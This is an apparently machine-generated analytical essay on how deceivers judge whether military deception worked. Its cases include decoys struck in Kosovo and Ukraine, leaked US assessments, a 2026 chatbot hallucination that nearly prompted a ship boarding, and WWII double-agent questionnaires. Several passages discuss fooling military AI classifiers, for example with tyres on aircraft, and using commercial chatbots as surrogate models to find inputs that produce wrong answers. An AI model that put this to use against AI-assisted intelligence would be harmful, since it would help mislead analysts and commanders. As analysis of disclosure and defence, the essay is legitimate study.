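A strike can come within minutes. According to an article on small-unit deception in Small Wars Journal (2026), the US Army must assume it is always under observation, because capable opponents can detect any electronic emission, locate it and immediately direct artillery at it. A strike is also easy to connect to a particular piece of false evidence, because the deceiver can see which decoy was hit. It usually means that the person or system authorised to fire rated the decoy worth a weapon, although a stray shot or a bombardment of the whole area could cause the same damage.

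The Serbs in Kosovo were well placed to see whether NATO bombed their decoys, since they were on the ground. They built a false bridge out of polyethylene sheeting 300 metres from a real one, and false tanks out of black logs and old lorry wheels. The Independent's *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* reports that NATO "destroyed" the false bridge many times and hit the log tanks many more times than the real ones. The article describes the findings of an internal US Air Force report, obtained by Newsweek, for which investigators searched Kosovo after the war.

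NATO counted few hits on decoys. *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* (Castle, 1999) reports that in September 1999 NATO published an assessment of 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. Investigators had confirmed 26 kills on site and accepted another 67 on the basis of several sources. Of the rest, 19 were duplicate reports, 60 could not be confirmed and nine, or 5% of the total, had hit decoys. Some of the 60 unconfirmed strikes may have hit decoys too, since a burnt log on lorry wheels would leave little for an investigator to find several weeks later.

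Whether the decoys took more hits than real tanks depends on how many real tanks NATO hit, and the estimates differ enormously. *Disjointed War* compares three of them.

| Who gave the figures | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars | How far they were checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Joint Staff, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 | The briefing slide didn't separate destroyed, damaged and merely engaged |
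| NATO headquarters, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 | At least two kinds of evidence for each strike |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 | Data from a team that inspected the sites |

The Yugoslav side claimed even smaller losses. General Pavkovic said his Third Army had lost seven tanks, three transporters and some guns. The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo* said nothing its reporter saw on a 400-mile tour contradicted him, though one journalist on the roads could have missed a lot.

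The lowest American figures also have critics. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*, Lieutenant Colonel Duvall, a deputy leader of the inspection team, said the team's job was to study the equipment that remained, not to count successful strikes. Newsweek's reporter replied in a letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine that Duvall had run the group studying fixed targets, and that NATO had suppressed the briefing by the group studying mobile ones. NATO argued that the Serbs had removed damaged vehicles. *Disjointed War* finds this unlikely on a large scale, because the Serbs had few heavy transporters, were constantly exposed to air attack and had little reason to take such risks for scrap. Its conclusion that few vehicles were destroyed seems the most reasonable. Nine decoys is far fewer than the higher count of 93 tanks, but not far short of the lower count of 14.

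The Serbs could therefore learn where and when NATO had dropped its bombs, but much less about why. NATO generally kept pilots at medium altitude to avoid air defences. The pilots had to identify each target positively, and they often couldn't. A strike on a log tank shows that the decoy looked enough like a tank from that altitude. The repeated attacks on the false bridge are stronger evidence, because they suggest that any checks NATO made between raids failed to catch the mistake. A NATO pilot writing for NDU Press (2019) saw more and more decoys as the war went on. Perhaps the hits encouraged the Serbs to build more, or perhaps the Serbs just had more time.

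Ukraine used similar feedback in 2022. It placed wooden copies of HIMARS, a truck-mounted American rocket launcher, where Russian drones would find them. The drones passed the locations to missile ships in the Black Sea, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles*. A senior Ukrainian official told the Washington Post that the copies had drawn at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles after a few weeks in the field, and that this early success had led Ukraine to make more. The Kyiv Independent (2022) and other outlets repeated the figure, but all took it from the Post, whose anonymous source was on the side that benefited from the story. The War Zone's *Ukraine Situation Report* put the number of real launchers at the front at 16. Nobody can work out how often the copies succeeded without knowing how many were on display, or how many missiles Russia fired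 at the real launchers.

Russia's strike claims were a second sign of this. A US diplomat said the Russians had claimed to hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent, and Promote Ukraine suggested that destroyed copies might explain the excess. But Russia could also have exaggerated for propaganda or counted some strikes twice, as NATO had done in Kosovo.

### When firing is cheap

The price of the weapon affects how much a strike reveals. Suppose that destroying a real launcher is worth $1 million to the attacker, and that every shot hits. The attacker should fire whenever

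chance that the launcher is real > cost of the weapon ÷ value of destroying the launcher

An attacker with a $500,000 missile should fire only if the launcher is more likely to be real than fake, but with a $400 drone, a 1 in 2,500 chance that it is real is enough. The deceiver sees a wrecked decoy in both cases, but the attacker who used the drone may have been almost certain that it was a fake. Real commanders also have to consider what else they could hit with the same weapon, which raises the threshold for firing, especially when weapons are scarce.

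By this reasoning, the cruise missiles Russia fired at wooden launchers in 2022 were fairly good evidence that it believed they were real HIMARS, though not conclusive, since it probably wanted to destroy HIMARS badly enough to risk wasting some missiles. Strikes by small drones are much weaker evidence. A mass-produced first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers by its video feed, costs $400 before adding a specific sensor and explosives, according to a Ukrainian commander cited by Maurin. High-end inflatable copies of armoured vehicles cost between $10,000 and $100,000, so a deceiver can lose an expensive decoy to a cheap drone and learn very little from it. The problem is likely to grow because long-range strike is becoming cheaper and more precise, according to a summary of deception research in Small Wars Journal (June 2025).

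A strike on a decoy doesn't prove that the decoy fooled the attacker. In January 2026, a drone from Rubicon, an elite Russian unit, hit a mock F-16 fighter at Kanatovo airfield, about 200 kilometres behind the front. Some Russians celebrated, but the drone's own video showed an air intake of the wrong shape and drooping wings, and even Rubicon acknowledged that it had hit a fake, according to the Croatian newspaper Večernji list in *Neugodno iznenađenje* (2026). The acknowledgement doesn't show when the crew realised. They may have noticed only afterwards, in which case the mock-up fooled them until impact. Or they may have known already and attacked to remove a nuisance or to show how far their drones could reach. A Ukrainian looking at the wreckage could not have told which had happened.

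Air-defence crews have a different reason to fire at doubtful targets, since ignoring a real threat can be disastrous. Since 2024 Russia has mixed unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones into its attacks on Ukraine. A lens makes them look much like armed drones on radar. They cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the swarms. If so, a crew could think an approaching drone was as likely to be harmless as armed and still be right to shoot. The Russians would learn from the shot that the crew couldn't safely separate the decoys from the armed drones in time, which is useful, but not that the crew believed this particular drone was armed.

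Ukraine now also sends decoy drones at Russia. The Ukrainian military commentator Oleksandr Kovalenko, quoted by Charter 97 in *Дальнобойные атаки ВСУ стали успешней* (2026), says that Russia usually fires missiles at them that cost far more than the drones, and that Russian war bloggers have complained about the tactic. Such complaints usefully supplement observations of missile launches because the bloggers have no obvious reason to flatter Ukraine, although Kovalenko has an obvious reason to repeat the complaints.

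A Ukrainian commander with the callsign Vector told CNN that his side had launched hundreds of decoys, "some empty, some carry a combat load", as Dagens relayed in *Russia faces a new challenge as Ukraine reveals clever strategy*. Independent verification is limited. Part of the aim is to make Russian air-defence systems switch on repeatedly, revealing where their radars are. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether the Russian crew believes a drone is armed, because turning on the radar to check reveals its position.

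## What do leaked and published assessments reveal?

An intelligence assessment is a written judgement of what the evidence means, such as that the tanks in a photograph are real. Analysts write it before a commander acts, so it reflects the software's output more directly than a troop movement or a strike does. A general may accept the assessment and still leave his reserve where it is because the roads have flooded. A deceiver watching only the reserve could not tell whether the decoy tanks had worked, but could find out by reading the assessment.

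Even so, analysts have usually compared the model's answer with other reports and edited the wording before it appears in an assessment. Outsiders came unusually close to seeing the raw answer during the Iran war of 2026. MizarVision, a Chinese start-up, used AI to label satellite pictures of US forces in the Middle East and shared them online in near real time, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Startup Publishes Satellite Intelligence on US Military in Middle East* (2026). If a photographed base had put out a decoy aircraft, the published labels could have shown people there whether the software took it for a real one. But the company chose which pictures to publish, its staff may have corrected the labels first, and the Chinese military may use different software.

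Such firms also have a commercial reason to exaggerate. Jing'an, another Chinese company, claimed to have locked onto more than 100 US warships and recorded over 100,000 military-related movements within days. US officials and former analysts told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that they doubted Chinese firms could penetrate American stealth communications. Publications like these prompted the United States to ask for a halt to the distribution of satellite imagery, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026). A halt would also have kept US forces from seeing the labels, but that mattered less than the attacks that had reportedly followed on bases MizarVision identified.

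Some armed forces would find any disclosure about an opponent's software useful. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, describe Chinese troops learning to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an enemy's AI misidentifies them. Even without moles to report how planted material is received, such forces could learn about assessments in several ways.

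| Route | Who decides what comes out | Example | What the outsider sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | The thief | Classified US documents posted on Discord, 2023 | Finished assessments, some with their sources and confidence levels |
| Press leak | Officials who talk and journalists who select | The Chinese ship, 2026 | A second-hand account of a wrong answer |
| Diplomatic protest | The protesting government | US satellite photographs shown to India, 1995 | Some of the evidence and the conclusion drawn from it |
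| Official remark | The speaker | Tyres on Russian bombers, 2024 | A general claim about what software finds difficult |
| Published post-mortem | Investigators and the officials who clear their report | The CIA's review of the Indian tests, 1998 | An explanation of a failure |
| Commercial publication | The company | MizarVision's pictures, 2026 | The labels, possibly after editing |

### A chatbot and a ship's cargo

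The near-boarding of the Chinese ship became public through a press leak. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September 2026, described an intelligence report that had circulated across the US military that spring. The report claimed that the ship, then in the Middle East, was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

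An analyst at Special Operations Command had written the report. Ynetnews, summarising CNN, reports that the analyst first entered intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined it with public information and with classified intercepts from government databases, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

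According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the report was formatted like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". CNN's sources described the error as a *hallucination*, a plausible but false statement produced by an AI system, and nobody alleged that China or anyone else had planted false evidence.

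The story revealed to any reader a good deal about this part of the American pipeline, but it left out much that a deceiver would want to know.

| Part of the process | What the report disclosed | What it left unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A question about intelligence on the ship's manifest | The wording of the question and of the manifest |
| Sources combined | Public information and classified intercepts | Which items the chatbot used, and which of them led to the error |
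| Software | A chatbot | Which one, and whether it was a commercial or a government product |
| Answer | Components of a nuclear weapons programme | What the ship was really carrying |
| Drafting | A second use of AI, to produce a standard report | Whether the analyst had any doubts about the first answer |
| Checking | Officials found the error shortly before the planned boarding | Who looked, what made them look, and whether an earlier check had failed |
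| Frequency | One source said it was not an isolated incident | How many others there had been |

A Chinese officer who saw American aircraft near the ship would have known only that something had aroused suspicion. The CNN story revealed that a model had produced the false claim, an analyst had passed it on, and commanders had started to act on it. The story therefore gives evidence about arrival, acceptance and decision, which few signals do.

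The story is most useful to someone who knows which ship it was. The ship's owner could compare the manifest and the real cargo with the chatbot's answer. That would be fairly close to querying the chatbot, although the owner still wouldn't know what the intercepts contained. Other readers know the chatbot's wrong answer but not the input that produced it.

TechRadar's *It almost started a war* notes that nobody has disclosed which verification procedures, if any, the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation, so it would be wrong to conclude that nobody had checked it. The story does establish that any earlier checks failed to stop the error before aircraft were in the air. A later check did work, which should worry a deceiver hoping to provoke a boarding.

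Many outlets repeated the story, but all of them took it from CNN, whose four sources were anonymous. Their versions differ in small ways. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, attributes the detail about armed personnel to two of the four sources, while Ynetnews attributes it to all of them. TechRadar's headline refers to nuclear arms on board instead of components. A deceiver who collected ten versions would still have only one piece of evidence, and some of the versions would contain mistakes.

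The reports also differ on a remark about the software. In Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian version of the story, a former senior US official says that internal government tools are mostly copies of commercial ones with a coat of paint on top. In Ynetnews, the official says only that they are not necessarily fundamentally different. The Romanian version would give a deceiver much more reason to study a commercial chatbot as a *surrogate model*, a stand-in for the government tool it can't reach.

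### Satellite photographs and India's nuclear tests

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and did not test another for 24 years. In late 1995 American satellites photographed activity at its test site at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The New York Times reported on 15 December that US intelligence experts suspected India was preparing for a test. Frank Wisner, the American ambassador, showed satellite photographs to senior Indian officials to press them not to test. India denied that it was about to test, and no test followed.

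Washington got the result it wanted after the protest, and perhaps because of it. But the Indians also learned from the protest that American analysts had noticed the work, and what the work looked like from above. Because the Indians knew what had happened at the site that month, they could compare their own activity with how the Americans had interpreted it.

In May 1998 India tested five nuclear devices over three days, and US intelligence gave no warning. The Indian journalist Raj Chengappa describes the precautions in *Weapons of Peace* (2000). Engineers worked mainly at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual place by morning. They hid cables, and visiting scientists wore army uniforms. After the tests, the New York Times reported that American officials thought the earlier disclosure might have helped India hide its preparations.

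The precautions fit that explanation, but they don't prove it. Any competent army that expects satellites overhead will work at night and cover its cables. India would have learned from the newspaper report alone that the Americans were watching Pokhran, whatever Wisner showed anyone. India also had its own remote-sensing satellites, including one launched in December 1995 that could pick out features about six metres across, so its specialists knew how sites look from orbit. Because shafts already existed, there was also less digging to hide.

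The surprise also had causes other than concealment. The CIA asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to review the failure. He found faults in collection and analysis, and criticised officials for assuming that India's new government would behave as the US government would in its place. The governing party had promised during its campaign to consider adding nuclear weapons to India's arsenal. According to press accounts at the time, a satellite photographed final preparations hours before the first explosion, but analysts didn't examine the pictures in time.

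The American disclosure therefore probably made India's concealment more precise, by showing which traces mattered, but was probably not the main cause of the failure. What India learned in 1995 was still useful 29 months later, in 1998, because the United States could not quickly change its satellites' orbits and a nuclear test still required shafts, cables and vehicles. A lesson about a particular version of a model might be useful for a much shorter time.

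### What officials say in public

Officials tend to describe AI software in general terms at conferences and in interviews. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a tool developed by the CIA. It ran on unclassified data, wrote annotated summaries and answered follow-up questions. Nand Mulchandani, the agency's chief technology officer, said that Osiris used several commercial models, but he wouldn't name the suppliers or say whether the CIA was using generative AI for anything major on classified networks.

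The Defense Department has since been more open about its own suppliers. In May 2026 it announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and quotes the department's plan to "streamline data synthesis". Such a list narrows a deceiver's choice of surrogate model, but the deceiver still lacks the analysts' version, instructions and data.

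Suppliers can reveal more about an AI tool than their customers do. *Your AI is Your Rifle*, Poulson's article about leaked material on the Pentagon's use of AI, describes how Corey Jaskolski searched satellite pictures for the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023. He expected the satellite to record red, green and blue in quick succession, so that the balloon would appear as overlapping coloured blobs. He drew the blobs by hand and gave the drawing to his company's AI tool, which found the balloon over South Carolina. This account reveals the pattern the tool was searching for, which a general statement that the military uses AI to search imagery would not. But it covers only one search for one object, so it doesn't show how often the tool fails.

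In 2023 satellite pictures showed car tyres laid across the wings of bombers at Russian air bases. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from small drones. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, discussed the tyres in September 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. She said many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings.

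The War Zone presented Moore's remark as US confirmation that the tyres were there to confuse missiles that compare a target with a stored image. Her remark supports a narrower claim, because she was talking about computer-vision models in general, and a program that finds aircraft in satellite pictures differs from a missile's guidance system. She could also say what tends to confuse such models without knowing why Russian crews put the tyres there.

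For a Russian officer, Moore's remark would still be better evidence than an undamaged bomber, which may not have been attacked. She worked with such models and was talking about the software itself. But she gave no failure rate and didn't say whether any model in operational use had the problem. Developers could also have added pictures of tyre-covered aircraft to their training data in the year between the first photographs and her remark, or afterwards.

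Fooling a classifier also doesn't necessarily save the aircraft. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones struck bombers at several Russian bases, and video from the drones showed tyres on some of the wings. Pilots were helping to steer the drones, so the strikes don't show whether Moore was right about software.

### A batch of stolen assessments

A leaked conclusion is hard to interpret without others to compare it with. In 2023 an unusually large set became public, where Russia could read them. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had been sharing classified documents with small groups on Discord, a chat service. The documents spread to other sites, and major news organisations began reporting on them in April. Many were briefing slides from February and March about the war in Ukraine.

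The slides contained estimates of things that Russia knew and the United States did not, such as how many Russian soldiers had died. One slide gave a range of 35,500 to 43,000. A Russian staff officer with the true number could see how far off the American analysts were, and in which direction. If Russia had been trying to make its losses look smaller, that error would have been a direct measure of the result. But an estimate that was too low would not have proved that the deception caused the error, since analysts also make mistakes when no one is deceiving them.

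On one slide, the analysts also rated their confidence in the estimates of both sides' losses and stocks as low. Their stated reasons included gaps in information, both armies' secrecy and information operations, and possible bias in what Ukraine was sharing. A Russian reader could infer that secrecy had made the Americans uncertain without necessarily making them believe anything false. Outsiders normally find it hard to apply Daniel and colleagues' distinction between creating ambiguity and misleading a target, but a written confidence level makes it easier. Ukraine, also a subject of these assessments, could learn that its ally was discounting some of its figures.

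The information about sources may have been the most damaging part of the leak. Some documents showed that the United States knew of planned Russian strikes in advance, which suggested that it was reading Russian military communications. The Washington Post reported that another document named a little-known satellite imaging capability. Knowing the sources behind an assessment helps a deceiver work out which channels carried the evidence. If the assessment cites an intercept in support of a false claim, the deceiver learns that the planted message was intercepted and used as evidence. If it cites satellite imagery against the claim, the deceiver learns why the forgery failed.

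A dated series can also supply the baseline that the Department of the Army wants planners to record. Suppose a deceiver first displays a false brigade on 10 February. If the slides show no brigade on 8 February, a "possible" brigade on the 14th and a "probable" one on the 20th, the deceiver can watch the belief form. Later slides are more useful if they also cite the evidence, because a real unit moving through the area might have caused the same change.

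Even from such a series, the deceiver would learn little about software. A briefing slide combines many reports that analysts have already interpreted, and a reader can seldom tell which sentences began as a model's output. The Discord documents are much better evidence of what US intelligence believed at the time than of how any program would respond to a slightly different decoy.

### Late, selected and possibly false

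The Discord documents were a few weeks old when the press found them. The ship story came out between three and six months after the event, and Moore made her remark about a year after the tyres appeared. All of these delays are too long for someone making an adversarial example. Disclosures this slow are more useful for deceptions that last for years, such as hiding a weapons programme.

Selection is harder to correct for than delay. Suppose that an AI system produces 1,000 intelligence reports and ten are wrong. If one in ten wrong reports reaches the press, but only one in a thousand correct ones does, the public will hear of about one of each, so about half of the publicized reports will be wrong even though the system is wrong only 1% of the time. A deceiver who judged the system by newspaper stories would greatly overestimate the chance of fooling it. Official announcements could produce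 the opposite error, because officials prefer to describe successes.

Someone may also alter a document before the deceiver sees it. The investigative group Bellingcat reported that a doctored copy of the Discord slide circulated on Telegram with the number of Russian dead cut to between 16,000 and 17,500. Russia could spot the change if it found both versions, but a deceiver with only one copy often can't tell whether someone has edited it or whether the target planted it.

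The target can also change the system once it knows what has come out. In the case of the ship, officials found the mistake months before CNN reported it, so they had time to add the missing check. But officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under inconsistent instructions, with no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information. A weakness that one command has fixed may therefore survive in another, and an outsider can't tell from the story which commands have fixed it.

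### Publishing a failure

Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons demanded an investigation in response to the ship story. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that they asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to the evidence and for greater public disclosure of the findings. They also wanted to know about other significant failures that had stayed secret.

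Publishing assessments lets analysts learn from mistakes made in other commands, which matters when many units use similar tools under different rules. The senators also worry that errors will weaken trust in American intelligence among the public and international partners, who can hardly judge whether the problem has been fixed if nobody will describe it. But an account precise enough to help an analyst avoid a mistake may also help an enemy cause it.

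The conflict is smaller for some findings than for others. A rule that analysts must trace every chatbot claim to an original document before circulating it helps all of them, and a deceiver who reads it learns mainly that the job has become harder. Few analysts need the exact words in a manifest that misled the chatbot, but a deceiver would learn from them an input that produces a known wrong answer. Investigators could publish the first kind of finding and share the second only with the people who can repair the software. They could also delay publishing the second until the repair is made, although the Indian case shows that some weaknesses last for years.

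Details of a failure can reach the press even when officials keep quiet. In late February 2026 a US missile hit a school in Iran and killed an estimated 120 children. Air Force Times reported that there was still no official explanation, but that sources briefed on preliminary findings had told CNN that Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated intelligence. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) relied on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that investigators had found two central failures, a missed note from an analyst and systems that didn't share information. The senators' letter, citing public reports, refers to an AI targeting platform that relied on outdated data.

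These accounts could all be partly true, since software can process old data that a person has failed to update. But they place the failure in different parts of the pipeline, which leaves a deceiver unsure which part is weak and the public unsure who was responsible. Both would learn more from an official account. In this case the public's claim to an explanation seems to outweigh the risk of helping a deceiver, because newspapers have already reported the basic weakness, a database that nobody had updated.

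Sometimes the publisher is a third party. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that it had disrupted an Iran-linked actor who was using its Claude models to compile targeting material on the US Navy. Schuler lists what the actor had gathered, including identifiers from ship and aircraft transponders, queries for commercial satellite imagery and an inventory of websites that expose naval movements. The US Navy could use this list to learn which public traces an opponent was collecting, and so where that opponent might have picked up a false one. The actor could read the same announcement, and had good reason to change its sources and switch to another company's model.

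## What did double agents' questions and decrypts reveal?

During the Second World War, Germany sent questions to *double agents*, spies who pretended to work for Germany but secretly worked for Britain. The British therefore regularly received lists of what Germany was trying to collect, much like the list in Anthropic's announcement. The questions and instructions that an intelligence service sends to its agents or sensors are its *tasking*. Tasking gives a deceiver useful feedback because a service usually has to reveal some of what it knows to ask for more.

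*The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972) describes how the British ran these agents. Masterman, an Oxford historian who chaired the committee that supervised them, wrote it in 1945 as a secret report. MI5, Britain's security service, caught some German spies soon after they landed, and others gave themselves up. MI5 offered the suitable ones the chance to keep reporting to Germany under its control. A case officer learned every detail of each agent's real and pretended lives so that the messages stayed consistent. Germany unwittingly paid for much of this, sending its supposed spies about £85,000 between 1940 and 1945.

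A lie from an agent worked only if the Germans already trusted him, so the agents had to send true reports for months or years first. If the Germans wanted to know about the airfield at Northolt, the agent or a stand-in went to look at it, as a real spy would. The Air Ministry then read the draft and might cross out three-quarters of it, leaving material that was true but harmless. From January 1941 the Twenty Committee, which took its name from the Roman numeral XX, or "double cross", met weekly to decide what the agents could send. Masterman lists seven aims for the system:

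1. to control as much as possible of the German spy network in Britain
2. to catch new spies
3. to learn about the people and methods of the German secret service
4. to learn about its codes and ciphers
5. to get evidence of German plans from the questions
6. to influence those plans through the answers
7. to deceive the Germans about British plans.

The sixth and seventh aims interfere with the fifth. Once an agent has sent a false report, some of the questions that come back will be about that report. Those questions interest a deceiver most, but they reveal less about what the Germans would have wanted to know anyway.

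### How a question becomes evidence

Masterman reasoned that the Germans would not ask many questions about the defences of south-east England if they meant to invade in the south-west. In December 1940 they asked an agent called Snow whether wires connected the poles in fields around Folkestone, how high the poles were and how far apart. Gliders can't land safely among such poles, so the questions suggested that somebody was still thinking about an invasion there.

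A reader can look at what a question takes for granted, what the questioner leaves out, and how the questions change after a particular report. The examples below and most of the interpretations in the third column come from Masterman. The alternatives in the last column are not his, but he would have had trouble ruling some of them out.

| What to look at | Example | What it suggested | What else could explain it |
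|---|---|---|---|
| What the question takes for granted | June 1941: where is the underground factory near Hawarden airfield? | The Germans believed there was one | They were testing a rumour |
| What the questioner leaves out | Late 1944: questions about gas warfare stop | Germany would not use gas and did not expect the Allies to | The Germans had found the answers elsewhere |
| A change of subject | Fighter airfields in 1940, bomber airfields in 1941 | Germany was now worried about British raids | A different German office was writing the questions |
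| A response to a false report | 1941: a £500 bonus for more exact news of a landing in Norway | False reports of an invasion had worried the Germans | They doubted the reports and wanted them checked |

The Norwegian bonus is good evidence that the false reports had arrived, because the Germans offered the money for more detail on the same subject. It is weaker evidence that they believed the reports. Similarly, a drone's second look at a decoy is better evidence that the decoy was detected than that it was mistaken for a real target.

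A question that takes something false for granted doesn't prove that a deception worked. Between March and July 1942 the Germans asked at least five times about a "crusher" tank. No such tank existed, and the British never found out where the Germans had heard of it. In November 1944 the Germans asked an agent where in London the physicist Lise Meitner ran the Uranium Research Institute. She was living in Sweden. If the British had been spreading a story about a new tank in early 1942, they might easily have concluded that it had prompted the questions about the "crusher".

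Omissions are usually weak evidence, since a service that has stopped asking one agent about beaches may be asking another. The British were unusually well placed to interpret them because they controlled nearly all of Germany's agents in Britain and so saw nearly all of the questions. But Masterman counts five other sources Germany had on the country, including aerial photographs, prisoners and neutral embassies.

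How far a question should change the reader's mind depends on how often it would have come anyway:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the question if the plan exists ÷ chance of the question if it does not)

Suppose the British put the odds of a landing in Kent at 1 to 3, or 25%. If the Germans would ask about poles in Kent 60% of the time when planning to land there, and 20% of the time otherwise, the question triples the odds to 3 to 3, or 50%. If the same German officer then sends the same question to a second agent, the British should barely change their estimate, because they have learned only that he is working from a list of questions. These numbers are invented, and the British could not measure the real ones, but the example shows why a routine question is weak evidence.

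The book's longest chain of reasoning concerns German questions about food. In autumn 1940 the Germans asked where Britain kept its food stores, which an invading army would need to find. By spring 1941 they were asking instead about the rations of meat, butter and eggs, and whether shoppers could get the amounts printed on their ration cards. In the summer they asked how much food was arriving from North and South America. MI5's officers concluded that Germany had given up hope of a quick victory and was trying to starve Britain by sinking its ships. In August they told the army command responsible for home defence that they did not expect a large attack on Britain that year. They also cited the orders some agents had received to lie low, which suggested that the Germans were saving them for 1942.

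The conclusion was right, but the British had reasons besides the questions to reach it. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in June, and Masterman says that the memorandum confirmed what the command already believed from other evidence. That autumn the Germans began asking about food stores again, including "underground" ones. MI5 considered a revived invasion plan but decided that a tighter blockade was more likely. The British had treated a similar question as evidence of an invasion in 1940, and they took it as evidence of a blockade a year later because they had changed their minds about what was likely.

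The questions also depended on which German office sent them. The Hamburg station wanted daily weather reports and news of the air force, Brest was interested in sabotage, and Brussels asked about the coast around Dungeness. An agent who moved from one station to another could have received quite different questions without any change in German plans.

### Tricycle's American questionnaire

In the summer of 1941 the Germans sent Dusko Popov, one of their most trusted agents, to the United States to build a new spy network, since they had lost most of the old one. Popov was a Yugoslav whom the British called Tricycle. He left Lisbon on 10 August carrying his questions in photographs small enough to fit under full stops on a page. The FBI enlarged them, and copies reached the British on 19 August.

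Masterman prints the full list, which runs to about three typed pages, a third of them on Hawaii. For the mainland the Germans mostly wanted totals, such as the number of bombers built each month or the growth of the national debt. For Hawaii they wanted sketches showing where the hangars, workshops, and bomb and fuel stores stood at named airfields. At Pearl Harbor, which Japan would attack on 7 December, they wanted the positions of the wharf, the piers, dry dock No. 1 and a new dry dock under construction, as well as the depth of the water and the number of anchorages.

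Masterman called the list a "sombre but unregarded warning". He thinks one could fairly deduce from it that Pearl Harbor would be the first target if the United States entered the war, and that plans for attacking it were well advanced by August. He thinks it was the Americans' job to interpret the list, but he regrets that the British did not stress its importance more. People have argued ever since about whether it was a warning and who should have acted on it.

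The knowledge assumed in the questions partly supports him. The Germans already had the names of the airfields, although they garbled some, and had heard about the new dry dock, so somebody had been collecting information about the base before Tricycle left. The contrast he draws with the mainland is also real, but he overstates it a little, because the Germans also wanted to know the location and capacity of individual flying schools in Canada.

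The omissions are harder to interpret. The section on Hawaii has no questions about which warships were in port on which days, or about American patrols, both of which anyone planning to sink the fleet would badly want to know. Its questions would suit a general survey of the base. But Japan had its own spy watching the ships from its consulate in Honolulu, so it may not have needed to ask a German agent. The Japanese pilots did not attack the base's fuel tanks, although the Germans had asked about them.

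Requests for detail were also common. By autumn 1942 the Germans had sent the agents in Britain questions on 288 airfields, air force stations and bombing ranges, and on 354 factories and firms. In February 1941 they had asked Tricycle for sketches of the Vickers aircraft works at Weybridge and Crayford. The Germans asked about too many places for a request for a sketch to be good evidence that a place would be attacked next.

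The questions also came from Germany, though it was Japan that attacked. Germany may have been asking on its ally's behalf. The two did share this kind of material later in the war, when Germany passed reports from a fictitious British-run agent in Ceylon to the Japanese military attaché in Berlin, who sent them on to Tokyo. But the questionnaire doesn't mention Japan.

The list was good evidence that somebody on the Axis side wanted a detailed layout of Pearl Harbor, and that was a good reason to take more care there. But it only weakly suggested that an attack was coming, and it gave no indication of when. Masterman was writing in 1945, when everyone knew which of the many places on Germany's lists had mattered.

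### Following a report to Berlin

A question usually came from the office that ran the agent, so it revealed little about what more senior people thought of the agent's reports. Ultra could show what happened to a report after it left that office. Masterman, whose book appeared before Ultra became public, refers to "secret sources".

By April 1940 the codebreakers at Bletchley Park were beginning to read the simple pencil-and-paper ciphers that the Abwehr, German military intelligence, gave to its spies. According to the history site HistoryNet, the codebreaker Dilly Knox had solved the Abwehr's version of the Enigma cipher machine by the end of 1941. Stations such as Madrid used this machine to relay their agents' reports to headquarters. Knox's section decrypted 140,000 such messages over the next three and a half years. The British could then read what an agent had sent, what his German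 controller made of it, and sometimes what the German armed forces did next.

The double agents helped the codebreakers keep reading Enigma messages. MI5 knew the exact words of an agent's report, so the codebreakers could look for them in the Enigma message that repeated it, which made the cipher easier to break.

The clearest example began, without British planning, with Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who had persuaded the Abwehr that he was spying in Britain. He was actually in Lisbon, inventing reports with the help of a tourist guide and library books. Early in 1942 his reports began to puzzle British officers, who found them in decrypts and could not match them to any real ships. On 2 April Bletchley Park decrypted one about a convoy supposedly about to leave Liverpool for Malta. According to HistoryNet, German units were ordered almost immediately to intercept it.

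There was no convoy, so no genuine sighting could have led to those orders. Most signals from a target's behaviour don't rule out a genuine cause in this way. The British could also see the report arrive and the navy act on it. They brought Pujol to England later that month and called him Garbo.

Intelligence services often grade reports for reliability, and a grade is the closest thing here to a classifier's score. But Masterman notes that the Germans often passed on their agents' reports without grading them, so the British had to estimate an agent's reputation from decrypts, payments, the questions he received and remarks made at face-to-face meetings, taken together. Some reputations rose and fell from month to month.

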